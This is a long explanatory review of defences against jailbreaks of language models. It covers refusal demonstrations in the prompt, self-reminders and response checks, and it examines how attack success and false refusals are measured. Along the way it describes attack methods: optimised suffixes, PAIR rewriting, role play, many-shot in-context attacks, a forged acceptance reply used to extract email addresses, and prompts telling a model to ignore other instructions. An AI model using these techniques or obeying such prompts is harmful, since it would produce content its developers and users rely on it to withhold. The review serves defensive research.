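# Defending language models against jailbreaks with in-context demonstrations and checks of the response

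## Jailbreaks, aligned models and how defences are measured

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as a ready-to-send phishing email. The developers can respond by retraining the model. They, or anyone else who runs the model, can also build a defence around it without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets). One such defence adds examples of refused requests to the text the model reads before it answers. Another checks the answer before the user sees it. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, regard such methods as the practical choice for anyone who cannot retrain a model.

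### Why a model that refuses can still answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Developers first train the model on a huge and varied body of text (pretraining), then on much less material to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The result is called an aligned model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses "alignment" in the narrow sense usual in this field, which is making sure that a model does not generate harmful content. The word has broader meanings elsewhere.

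Refusal training does not delete what the model learned in pretraining. It makes refusals likely on certain kinds of request, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave two reasons why it leaves gaps:

- Competing objectives. Training rewards the model for continuing text plausibly, for following instructions and for being safe. A prompt can set these aims against each other, so that a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation.
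- Mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more ground than safety training. Some inputs, such as requests in a rare language or an odd format, are therefore ones that the model can understand but never learned to refuse.

Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time. They succeeded on all 32 prompts in a set drawn from the developers' red-teaming, the deliberate search for weaknesses before release. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model resists when they are used one at a time.

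Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models to close the gaps, because the conflict between objectives comes from what training optimises, and a more capable model has more abilities that safety training may not cover. They also argued that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. This matters for any check that relies on a smaller model, because an attacker can ask the larger model to answer in a form that the smaller one cannot interpret.

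The main families of attack are these:

- Optimised text strings: a program searches for a string of characters that makes a refusal unlikely when the attacker adds it to a request.
- Rewriting by a second model: another language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt.
- Role play: the prompt gives the model a character or a fictional scene in which answering appears to be in order.
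- Many examples: the prompt opens with a long run of harmful requests and compliant answers for the model to imitate, which researchers call many-shot jailbreaking.
- Gradual multi-turn steering: the conversation starts harmlessly and moves towards the forbidden subject a little at a time.

### Where a defence can act

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot for a phishing email and wraps the request in a jailbreak. The model receives the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any attached documents as one sequence of tokens. As Bayoumi and colleagues point out, no separate channel marks which parts are instructions and which are material to work on.

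A defence can act before the model reads a prompt, either by blocking the prompt with a filter or by paraphrasing it in the hope of breaking the attack. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of external safeguards, describes early filters that measured how improbable a prompt's wording was. These filters caught optimised strings, which look like gibberish, but were of little use against attacks in ordinary prose.

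The defender can also add text to the context, which is everything the model reads before it starts to write. This text may be a reminder to be safe or a set of demonstrations. A demonstration, or "shot", is an example request with its response. Demonstrations work through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context and applies it to the next item without changing its weights. The in-context defence (ICD) adds demonstrations of refused harmful requests to the context of every query. An in-context attack uses the same mechanism, but its demonstrations pair harmful requests with answers.

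A defence can also act at a third point, during generation, by reading the model's internal activity or shifting the probabilities of the next token. This generally requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models do not have.

Finally, the defender can use a response check, which is any step that judges the finished response for harm and can block or replace it. The judge may be a prompted language model or a guard model. A prompted judge is often a fresh instance of the model that answered, and the check is then called self-examination. A guard model is a separate model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

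Demonstrations change what the model writes. If they work, the model doesn't write the phishing email, but they also sit in the context of every harmless query and can alter those answers too. A response check changes only what the system releases. The model may well write the phishing email, and the check then determines whether the system releases it. In Wang and colleagues' formal terms, an attack on a system with a response check succeeds only if the response is harmful and the check allows it. Because writing and release are separate steps, Bayoumi and colleagues could save each response that their check blocked and work out afterwards what the system would have released without the check.

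The difference matters in practice when a model does more than chat. In a survey that includes their own experiments, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent, a system in which the model plans, stores notes and operates software tools. Under an attack aimed at the planning stage, a defence called Self-Eval cut harmful final responses to zero, but about 94% of the agent's plans were still unsafe. A check on the final response cannot undo an action the agent has already taken.

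### The rates

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attack attempts, that end in a harmful response. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a given harmful behaviour $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x'_i, y),$$

where $x'_i$ is the model's response to the $i$-th attack prompt and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

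A defence tested with one try per request will look much stronger than the same defence tested with fifty. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison that credited one attack with 89% success and a rival with 31%. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response on each try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The researchers also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each at a very high randomness setting, and got at least one response that counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

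The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the defended system declines. An attack success rate can be uninformative without it. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, two defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, brought attack success to 0% on both models by refusing every prompt, including the harmless ones.

A response check is a detector, with a true positive rate (the share of harmful responses it flags) and a false positive rate (the share of harmless responses it flags). Both affect the rates for the whole system. If an attack draws a harmful response to 40% of requests and the check flags 90% of harmful responses, harmful responses to 4% of requests still get through. If the model declines 5% of harmless requests and the check wrongly blocks 2% of the remaining answers, the false refusal rate is 6.9%. The first calculation assumes that the check works as well on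 jailbroken responses as on ordinary harmful text, but attackers have a strong incentive to elicit responses that the check misses.

### Fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

A static evaluation tests a defence on a fixed set of attack prompts written without that defence in mind. It is easy to run and repeat, but it does not account for attackers who try again after a prompt fails.

In a transferred attack, the attacker develops a prompt against one model and then uses it on another. Zou and colleagues used small open models to search for attack strings, then tried the strings on commercial models. At least one string worked on GPT-3.5 for 86.6% of 388 harmful requests, and on Claude 2 for 2.1%. Even if a transferred prompt took a lot of computation to find, the test is still static if none of that computation was directed at the defence.

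An adaptive evaluation lets the attacker revise the attack while the defence is running. Bayoumi and colleagues call a test static if the attacker uses one prompt from a fixed benchmark, and adaptive if the attacker makes several attempts and rewrites the prompt between them. In their experiments, attack success was 8 to 40 percentage points higher with ten attempts than in the static test.

### The benchmarks

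AdvBench, released by Zou and colleagues in 2023, includes 500 harmful instructions. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone and the rest with images. XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), measures false refusals with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Its designers traced many wrong refusals to oversensitivity to particular words, such as "kill" in a harmless question about how to kill a stuck computer process.

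AdvBench is no longer a good test of defences. Bayoumi and colleagues tried it on two small open models and dropped it because attacks succeeded only 0.7% of the time with no defence in place. On HarmBench, the same undefended models gave harmful responses to 34.0% and 21.7% of prompts. A defence that cut attack success on plain AdvBench requests to zero would therefore remove less than one percentage point on these models, and a high score from 2023 is little guide to what a defence would add to a current model. The requests are still useful for building attacks. Mia and colleagues put 50 of them through nine jailbreak methods, and undefended Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses 34% of the time on average and 76% under the strongest method.

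Some requests labelled harmful in the literature are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on adult dating apps in one widely used set of 160 requests. A defence tested on such a set scores higher for refusing requests it should let through.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The simplest way to score a response is to search it for stock phrases of refusal. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful if the response has at least ten characters, does not start with an error message and contains none of 30 phrases. This takes very little computation, even on some 215,000 responses. But it wrongly counts a refusal in unusual words as a success for the attacker, and a harmful answer that includes an apology as a refusal. The score also depends on details that should not matter.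 Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the model generates could shift attack success by up to 30% under phrase matching.

Phrase matching could overstate the success of the in-context defence in particular. Demonstrations of refusals give the model stock phrases to copy, and a response that opens with one of these phrases and then answers the request would be counted as a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues included responses of this type in their test for judges, and many of the classifiers then in use did badly on the test's unusual cases.

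Most recent studies use a judging model instead. Its mistakes affect the result in a way that Chouldechova and colleagues write down exactly. If $\alpha$ is the true share of harmful responses, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. A judge that misses harm makes any defence look good. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on the same 596 responses with human labels. HarmBench's own trained classifier found 97% of the harmful ones, though about a sixth of what it flagged was harmless. Three small chat models with a grading prompt found 65%, 17% and 6%. With the weakest of them as judge, a system that answered every harmful request would score about 6%. Gao did not tune the grading prompts, so better wording might have helped.

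Using one judge throughout a study does not remove the problem. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that their comparisons between defences are valid because the same classifier scored everything, but by the formula above, this is true only if the classifier's error rates are the same for each defence. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful responses half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates can still be 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system. Defences that change the style of the responses, as demonstrations do, are the most likely to have this problem.

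Human review is the standard for checking automated judges, and the results vary widely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with several thousand human labels and found accuracy close to chance. However, the study labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which make up most responses to attacks and which any judge classifies correctly. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the main judge matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors overstated the attacker's success. The human raters in that study agreed with each other on 89% of responses, so the correct label was unsettled for about one in nine.

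Part of that disagreement is about what counts as harm. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt at the harmful task as harmful even if the code would not run. Schwinn and colleagues count a partial answer with heavy caveats as harmful, while Mia and colleagues require meaningful help, such as usable instructions. A vague, hedged reply to the request for a phishing email could therefore count as a successful attack in Schwinn and colleagues' study and a successful defence in Mia and colleagues' study.

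## Adding examples of refusals to the prompt

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) proposed the in-context defence. (Zeming Wei is a different person from the first author of *Jailbroken*.) The defence shows the model a few refusals just before it answers each query, whether or not the query is harmful.

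### The procedure

The defender prepares the demonstrations once and then reuses them:

1. Collect a few harmful requests. Zeming Wei and colleagues took theirs from AdvBench.
2. Collect a refusal for each request. The easiest way is to put the request to an aligned model directly. With no jailbreak around it, a plainly harmful request will usually draw a refusal. The researchers had Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, write theirs.
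3. Place the $k$ pairs of request and refusal before every user query, and let the model answer as usual.

If $x$ is the user's query and $r_i$ is the refusal of harmful request $x_i$, the model receives

$$[\,x_1, r_1, x_2, r_2, \ldots, x_k, r_k, x\,]$$

instead of $x$ alone. The defender does not have to work out which queries are attacks, since all of them get the same treatment.

Suppose the company with the chatbot uses two shots. The first pairs a request for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords with the response "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The second pairs a request for a forged doctor's note with the response "I can't help with making a false document." The user's real question, which might be how to descale a kettle, comes after both shots. The shots include requests for two harmful tasks but nothing that would help anyone carry them out, so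 the company can store, share or publish them without much worry.

Chat software usually labels demonstrations as earlier turns of the conversation, so the model reads a record in which it appears to have already refused. An open-source implementation, panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.icl*, works this way. By default, it inserts one demonstration, a refused request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, after the system prompt and before all of the user's messages. If the user asks a single question, the demonstration comes directly before it. In a longer conversation, the demonstration stays at the top while the latest message moves further away from it with every turn.

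### The same method as an attack

In the in-context attack, which Zeming Wei and colleagues introduced in the same paper, harmful answers $a_i$ take the place of the refusals, and $x$ is the request that the attacker actually wants answered:

$$[\,x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \ldots, x_m, a_m, x\,]$$

The attacker normally cannot write to the system prompt or the model's earlier turns, so they put the whole sequence in the user's message. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, and because it uses ordinary prose, filters that look for improbable wording are unlikely to detect it.

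Examples are harder to obtain for the attack than for the defense. Any aligned model will supply refusals, but the attacker must collect harmful answers before starting. These answers don't have to come from the model under attack, and the attacker can reuse them.

With ten demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 87% of requests to Vicuna. The paper includes a theorem on why a few examples can be enough to shift a model toward complying or refusing.

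### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the defence on open models of the time, including Vicuna and Llama 2. They drew both the test requests and the demonstrations from AdvBench. Some demonstrations may work better than others, so they repeated the draw three times and averaged the results. They used a list of refusal phrases and a judging model to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The rates are shares of harmful requests that got a harmful response.

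| Attack | Model | No defence | With refusals in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred suffix | Vicuna | 60% | 12% with one example, 4% with two |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 59% | 48% |
| GCG, optimised with the defence in place | Average of three models | 65% | 40% |
| AutoDAN, optimised with the defence in place | Vicuna | 91% | 81% |
| In-context attack with ten examples | Vicuna | 87% | 56% with two examples |

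Zou and colleagues found their attack strings with a search method called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). A suffix is one of these strings added to the end of a request. PAIR is an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt. AutoDAN automatically searches for prompts that read like ordinary language.

The first row makes the defence look strong, because two short refusals nearly stopped an attack that had worked more than half the time. PAIR started with almost the same success rate, but the defence lowered it by only 11 percentage points.

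There are at least two plausible reasons for this gap. One is that the search tunes a suffix to work after certain text, so a defender who changes the surrounding text may break the suffix, whatever the new text is about. Results for SmoothLLM, a quite different defence that makes small random changes to copies of the prompt, fit this explanation. In *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, GCG suffixes succeeded on 80% of requests to undefended Vicuna, but only 4% when the same suffixes were reused against SmoothLLM. The success rate of PAIR's prompts fell only from 69% to 55%. SmoothLLM contains no examples of refusals, yet the pattern is much the same as in the table above. Some of the fall from 60% to 4% with demonstrations may therefore have little to do with their content. Placing unrelated text of the same length before the query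 would help to separate the two effects.

The other reason is that PAIR rewrites the harmful request, often as part of a story or a professional task, so it no longer looks much like the examples that the model has just seen refused. A suffix attack leaves the request in the same blunt form as those in the demonstrations and adds the string after it. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that the defence should do worst against attacks in fluent prose, which people without technical skills can write by hand.

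### When the attacker optimises against the defence

According to Chao and colleagues, attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on worst-case attack success. Zeming Wei and colleagues went further than many researchers of that period by running GCG and AutoDAN with the refusals already in the context, so that the search could find text that worked despite them.

The defence still helped somewhat against GCG, reducing the average attack success rate from 65% to 40%. It helped very little against AutoDAN on Vicuna, where four out of five requests still got a harmful response.

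The researchers ran the GCG attacks behind the 40% figure for 100 steps, while Chao and colleagues give 500 as GCG's default. The comparison between undefended and defended models is fair if both runs had the same budget, but 40% is not an upper limit. A longer search might close part of the gap, particularly if the refusals mostly slow the attacker down. The figure is also an average over three models, and GCG's success can vary widely between models. In Chao and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 80% of requests to undefended Vicuna and 3% of requests to undefended Llama 2, so the average may not be close to the rate for any of the three models.

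The attacker in these white-box tests has more information than most real attackers would. GCG needs the model's weights, and the attacker also knows which demonstrations the defender is using. Someone running an open model on their own computer can delete the demonstrations, so the defence cannot stop that person. It protects a service whose operator controls the prompt, and users of such a service usually see neither the weights nor the demonstrations. The results are therefore best read as a stress test of the defence, not as a forecast of what ordinary users would achieve.

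### Refusals against harmful answers

In the last row of the table, the prompt contains both the defender's and the attacker's demonstrations. The model first reads the defender's two refusals, then the user's query, which contains the attacker's ten harmful answers followed by the request. Adding the refusals reduced attack success from 87% to 56%.

This is a respectable result for two refusals outnumbered five to one by the attacker's examples. If every example had counted equally, the refusals might have made hardly any difference. But the attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the defender is at a disadvantage for several reasons.

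The attacker chooses how many examples to use after the defender has fixed the number of refusals in the prompt. Adding examples lengthens only the attacker's one message, while each added refusal lengthens every query, including harmless ones. The attacker's examples are also closer to the final request. The service's maximum message length limits how many examples the attacker can use, and that maximum has grown a great deal since 2023.

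The defence did less well in later tests against longer attacks. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten refusals in the prompt against an attack with 32 harmful examples. On requests from HarmBench, the attack's success rate fell from 63.5% to 55.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.2% to 9.7% on GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues were presenting a competing defence, so they had no special reason to optimise this one. But their own method also uses a refusal demonstration, and much of its better result comes from placing the refusal after the request.

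### A reminder without examples

A plain instruction might work as well as demonstrations. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested such an instruction in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. Their self-reminder puts one piece of text before the user's query and another after it. The first begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and asks the model to answer the query responsibly. The second repeats the reminder. The text contains no examples and is the same for every query.

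Xie and colleagues combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful instructions to make 580 attacks, and ran each attack five times. Nearly all the jailbreaks gave the model a persona that did not have to follow the usual rules. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on ChatGPT more than 20% of the time, so the attack success rate for ChatGPT without a defense was bound to be fairly high.

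| Model | No defence | With self-reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

Vicuna gained the least. Xie and colleagues argue that this is because its developers put little emphasis on safety in training, and a reminder can only help if the model has learned the behaviour it refers to. A demonstration might work better here, since it shows the model what a refusal looks like instead of only asking for responsible behaviour. The results of the two methods on Vicuna seem to support this but do not settle it, because the studies used different harmful requests and different versions of the model. Zeming Wei and colleagues also got their best results against suffixes, while Xie and colleagues used role play written by people.

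Requests for openly harmful material, such as blackmail letters and malicious software, were easier to defend against than requests for misinformation. The researchers suggest that openly harmful requests contain words with obvious ill intent and may have received more attention in safety training. Jailbreaks that forbade the model to give warnings or to mention being a responsible AI were among the hardest to stop.

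The reminder worked best when it was placed on both sides of the query, less well when it came only before, and worst when it came only after. When Zeming Wei and colleagues compared their demonstrations with a safety instruction, they put the instruction in the system prompt, on only one side of the query, so they may have tested against a weaker reminder than the one Xie and colleagues recommend. Wording also mattered, but less than position. A version that praised the model did slightly better than one that warned it, and a version that GPT-4 had refined automatically did better than the handwritten one.

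Xie and colleagues also wrote two attacks by hand that told ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's text. The reminder still mostly worked, but this is a much weaker test than an automated search for attacks against the defended model.

Another of their experiments, which tried to get ChatGPT to reveal people's email addresses, shows more clearly where a reminder is weak. When the attacker used a single jailbreak prompt, the reminder to be responsible cut success from 62.6% to 21.0% for one group of addresses. When the attacker added a forged reply in which ChatGPT appeared to accept the jailbreak, the reminder cut success only from 93.2% to 80.0%. The researchers think the forged acceptance weakened the reminder. The forged reply resembles an in-context attack with one very short example.

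Using both methods together can make a model less safe. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that examples improved safety by up to 4.5% when the system prompt gave the model a role ("You are a safe AI assistant") but reduced it by up to 21.2% when the prompt set a task ("Generate safe responses"). The self-reminder has elements of both, because it tells the model what to be and then how to answer, so a defender would have to test the combination.

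### Does the evidence support the claims?

Zeming Wei and colleagues claim, roughly, that the in-context defence reduces jailbreaks, adds little overhead, and does not harm ordinary use. It did reduce jailbreaks for the attacks and models they tested, to the varying degrees shown in the table. It is less clear how far this result extends to other attacks and models.

AdvBench supplied both the demonstrations and the test requests, which makes the test easier than it should be. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that AdvBench contains several dozen requests that amount to asking how to build a bomb, and the sample demonstration in Zeming Wei and colleagues' paper shows a refusal on the same subject. With that demonstration in the prompt, part of the test measures whether the model will refuse requests very similar to the one refused in the example.

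Near-duplicates alone cannot explain the results, because they make up perhaps one in ten of the roughly 500 requests, while the success rate of suffix attacks fell by 56 percentage points. The similarity in style is probably more important. *Behind the Mask* (2025) points out that AdvBench requests are mostly direct about their harmful intent, and for that reason hides the intent in its own test set inside technical design tasks. Two examples of refusing blunt requests show a model how to treat a third blunt request, but they may not help much with a harmful request that looks like an engineering problem. These experiments do not test that case.

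The scoring also introduces some uncertainty, although the direction is hard to predict. Chao and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels on 300 responses and found that matching refusal phrases agreed with the humans only 56% of the time. This method counted 64% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks and missed 9% of the real ones, so most of its errors overstated the attacks' success. But none of those responses came from a model that had just read several refusals, so the comparison does not cover the problem of copied refusal phrases. Zeming Wei and colleagues also used a judging model, which should have caught some errors of both kinds.

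The reported overhead is 2% or less. That is believable for one or two short examples, because a model processes input much faster than it generates text. It may not hold for the larger number of examples a defender might want against a ten-shot attack.

The claim that the defense does not harm general performance has the weakest support. The evidence comes from GLUE, a collection of short language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended two-turn questions. The defended models scored close to the undefended ones on both. Later measurements are broadly consistent with this. Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score fell from 7.1 to 6.9 with ten refusals in the prompt.

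Xie and colleagues also used GLUE to test the self-reminder. Most scores barely moved and a few improved. The largest drop was from 72.9% to 69.0%, on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They suggest that the reminder made ChatGPT more cautious, so it chose "neither" too often. They also noticed that ChatGPT added more statements about being a responsible AI, which GLUE does not penalise but users might find tiresome.

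Neither benchmark tests whether the model has started to refuse harmless questions that sound harmful, which is the side effect one would most expect from a prompt full of refusals. Detecting it takes a different kind of test. Chao and colleagues, for example, matched each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same subject. One harmful request is for a business plan for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart asks for a description of businesses that have misused charitable donations. Even without a defence, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of these harmless requests. Adding demonstrations could make a model like that refuse considerably more of them without changing its GLUE score.

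*DeepInception* (2023), a paper about an attack, gives early evidence that a demonstration can make a model refuse a harmless request. In one case, Llama 2 with the in-context defence declined a plain request for a science-fiction story, citing the crime mentioned in the demonstration. The model seems to have treated the demonstration as part of the user's request. This is a single example, chosen by researchers who wanted to show a weakness, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

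The percentages from Zeming Wei and colleagues, and from Xie and colleagues, all describe models from 2023, which developers have since replaced several times. They show that a few example refusals could change a model's behaviour a great deal under some attacks and only slightly under others, but a company choosing a defence today would need to measure the effect again on its own model.

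## Why a few examples change what a model refuses

Demonstrations do not change a model's weights, so it is not obvious why two refusals or ten harmful answers should change its response to the next request. Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that the model uses the examples as evidence about what kind of text should come next. The other is that reading the examples works like brief fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Both explain why more examples of a behaviour make it more likely, so that effect alone is not evidence for one over the other.

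### Examples as evidence

Zeming Wei and colleagues picture a language model $P$ as a mixture of two simpler ones, a harmful component $P_H$ that answers harmful requests and a safe component $P_S$ that refuses them:

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S.$$

Safety training makes the harmful component's weight $\lambda$ small, but the researchers think it is unrealistic to expect it to be exactly zero, because the training data contain harmful text. Demonstrations change the weights of the harmful and safe components, but not the components themselves. By Bayes' rule, the component more likely to have produced the examples gains weight for the text that follows, so harmful answers in the context raise $\lambda$ and refusals lower it.

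The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Requests carry no evidence. Both components give a request the same probability, so only the responses can shift the weights.
- Each component ignores the context. Its response depends on the current request and not on earlier examples.
- The components are easy to tell apart. A typical harmful answer is more than $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under the harmful component as under the safe one, and the reverse holds for a typical refusal. The number $\Delta$ measures how much each example reveals.

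Let the risk of a prompt be the expected harmfulness of the response, on a scale from 0 to 1. To bring the model's risk within $\epsilon$ of the harmful component's, it is enough to use $k$ harmful demonstrations, where

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\big(2/(\lambda\epsilon)\big)}{\Delta}.$$

To bring it within $\epsilon$ of the safe component's, it is enough to use $k$ refusals, where

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\big(2/((1-\lambda)\epsilon)\big)}{\Delta}.$$

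The proof compares the components using the ratio of their probabilities of producing the whole prompt. Under the first two assumptions, this ratio is a product with one factor per example. Each factor is at most $e^{-\Delta}$, so with $k$ examples the ratio is at most $e^{-k\Delta}$. The remaining gap in risk shrinks just as fast, so a few examples can be enough.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.01$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The first bound is $\ln(20{,}000)/2$, or about 4.95, so the attacker needs five harmful demonstrations. The second is $\ln(202)/2$, or about 2.65, so the defender needs three refusals. If each harmful example multiplies the odds in favour of the harmful component by exactly $e^2$, or about 7.4, its weight grows like this:

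| Harmful examples | Weight of the harmful component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 5 | 99.6% |

The attacker needs more examples than the defender because the model starts out mostly safe. But this advantage grows only with the logarithm of $1/\lambda$. If training cut $\lambda$ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, the attacker would need eight examples instead of five.

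### Where the theorem breaks down

The bounds give numbers of examples that are sufficient, but the number of refusals may be far more than necessary. In the worked example, the undefended model puts only 1% of its weight on the harmful component, so its risk is within 0.01 of the safe component's even with no refusals. The bound does not reflect this because the proof drops a factor of $\lambda$. Zeming Wei and colleagues note that the theorem fits their experiments, in which one or two refusals had an effect while the attack used more examples. This is weak support for the theorem, since they tested the refusals against attacks that it does not describe.

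This account leaves out the effect of adversarial suffixes. A suffix is part of the request, and the account assumes that a request's wording cannot shift the weights on the harmful and safe components. Vicuna gave harmful answers to only about 1% of plain AdvBench requests. If the harmful component nearly always answers, its weight must be about 1%, and it can explain about one percentage point of any attack's success. When suffixes worked on 60% of requests, nearly all the harmful answers must therefore have come from the safe component. Adding refusals only moves the model closer to that component, so under this account it could not have cut the rate to 4%, but it did. The account could be repaired by treating the wording of a request as evidence too. A suffix would then add weight to the harmful component and refusals would remove it, but the defender would need extra refusals in proportion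 to the suffix's strength.

Another problem is the assumption that each component ignores the context, which implies that the tenth example should multiply the odds of a harmful answer by as much, on average, as the first. On Vicuna, the first harmful example multiplied those odds by about nine, each of the next four by about 1.75, and each of the five after that by about 1.5. These figures alone do not refute the assumption, because averaging over easy and hard requests can also produce this kind of decline.

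Later work does point to diminishing returns. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the Bayesian idea but let evidence build up more slowly than the number of examples $N$:

$$\ln\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $c$ is the behaviour in the examples, $c'$ is its absence and $x$ is the context. The constant $b$ reflects the model's initial leaning, while $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set how fast the evidence grows. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, going from four examples to sixteen would double the evidence instead of quadrupling it.

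Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 examples answered as, for instance, a narcissist or a psychopath would, then asked whether various statements were something it would say. They also used activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activations towards or away from a persona. Steering moved the whole curve sideways, as a change in $b$ would, so a model steered towards a persona needed fewer examples to adopt it. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. These tests used yes-or-no questions about personality, and refusals may not follow the same curve.

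In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) included harmful requests from HarmBench and compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with its aligned version. In their fitted curves, the aligned version had a lower initial probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. In the theorem's terms, training had reduced $\lambda$ and left the harmful component intact. However, across seven aligned models, formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well as the Bayesian one. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.160 for an ordinary logistic curve. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning.

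The proof also predicts that the order of the examples makes no difference, because it multiplies one factor per example and a product is the same in any order. This prediction fails more clearly, since reordering the same examples makes a large difference in experiments. Chen and colleagues also found large differences when they moved a single refusal. A formula that depends only on the number of examples, like the one from Bigelow and colleagues, has the same limitation.

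### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

The second account starts from how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes text. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result for each token. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for some token when there are no examples, $a + \delta$ its output when there are, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the block would produce the same output without the examples if $W$ changed by

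$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

The examples leave the stored weights unchanged, but they affect that token exactly as a small edit to the weights would, because $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta)$.

This result holds for any context and any weights, even those of an untrained network, so it is not evidence that the model has learned anything from the examples. The edit also differs for each token, whereas real fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for all inputs.

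As the model reads more of the context, the edits form a sequence that can be written as gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train networks. But Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from algebra, since any series of additive changes can be written that way with a suitable loss (the quantity that training reduces). They derive an exact match with a meaningful training objective only for a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights. In that case, reading the examples is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. This shows that a transformer can learn this way, but it doesn't show that a chat model does so when it reads harmful answers.

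Chen and colleagues apply the idea to many-shot jailbreaking. They suppose that reading $N$ harmful examples acts like a small training step on those examples. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the model's weights, and $\eta$ the step size. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of rates at which the activations $Z$ for a query $x$ change as the weights change. A first-order approximation then gives the shift in the activations:

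$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\eta\, J(x)\,\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_N}{N}.$$

Each example pushes the activations in the same direction as fine-tuning on it would. This approximation ignores terms of order $\eta^2$ and higher, so it is accurate only for small steps.

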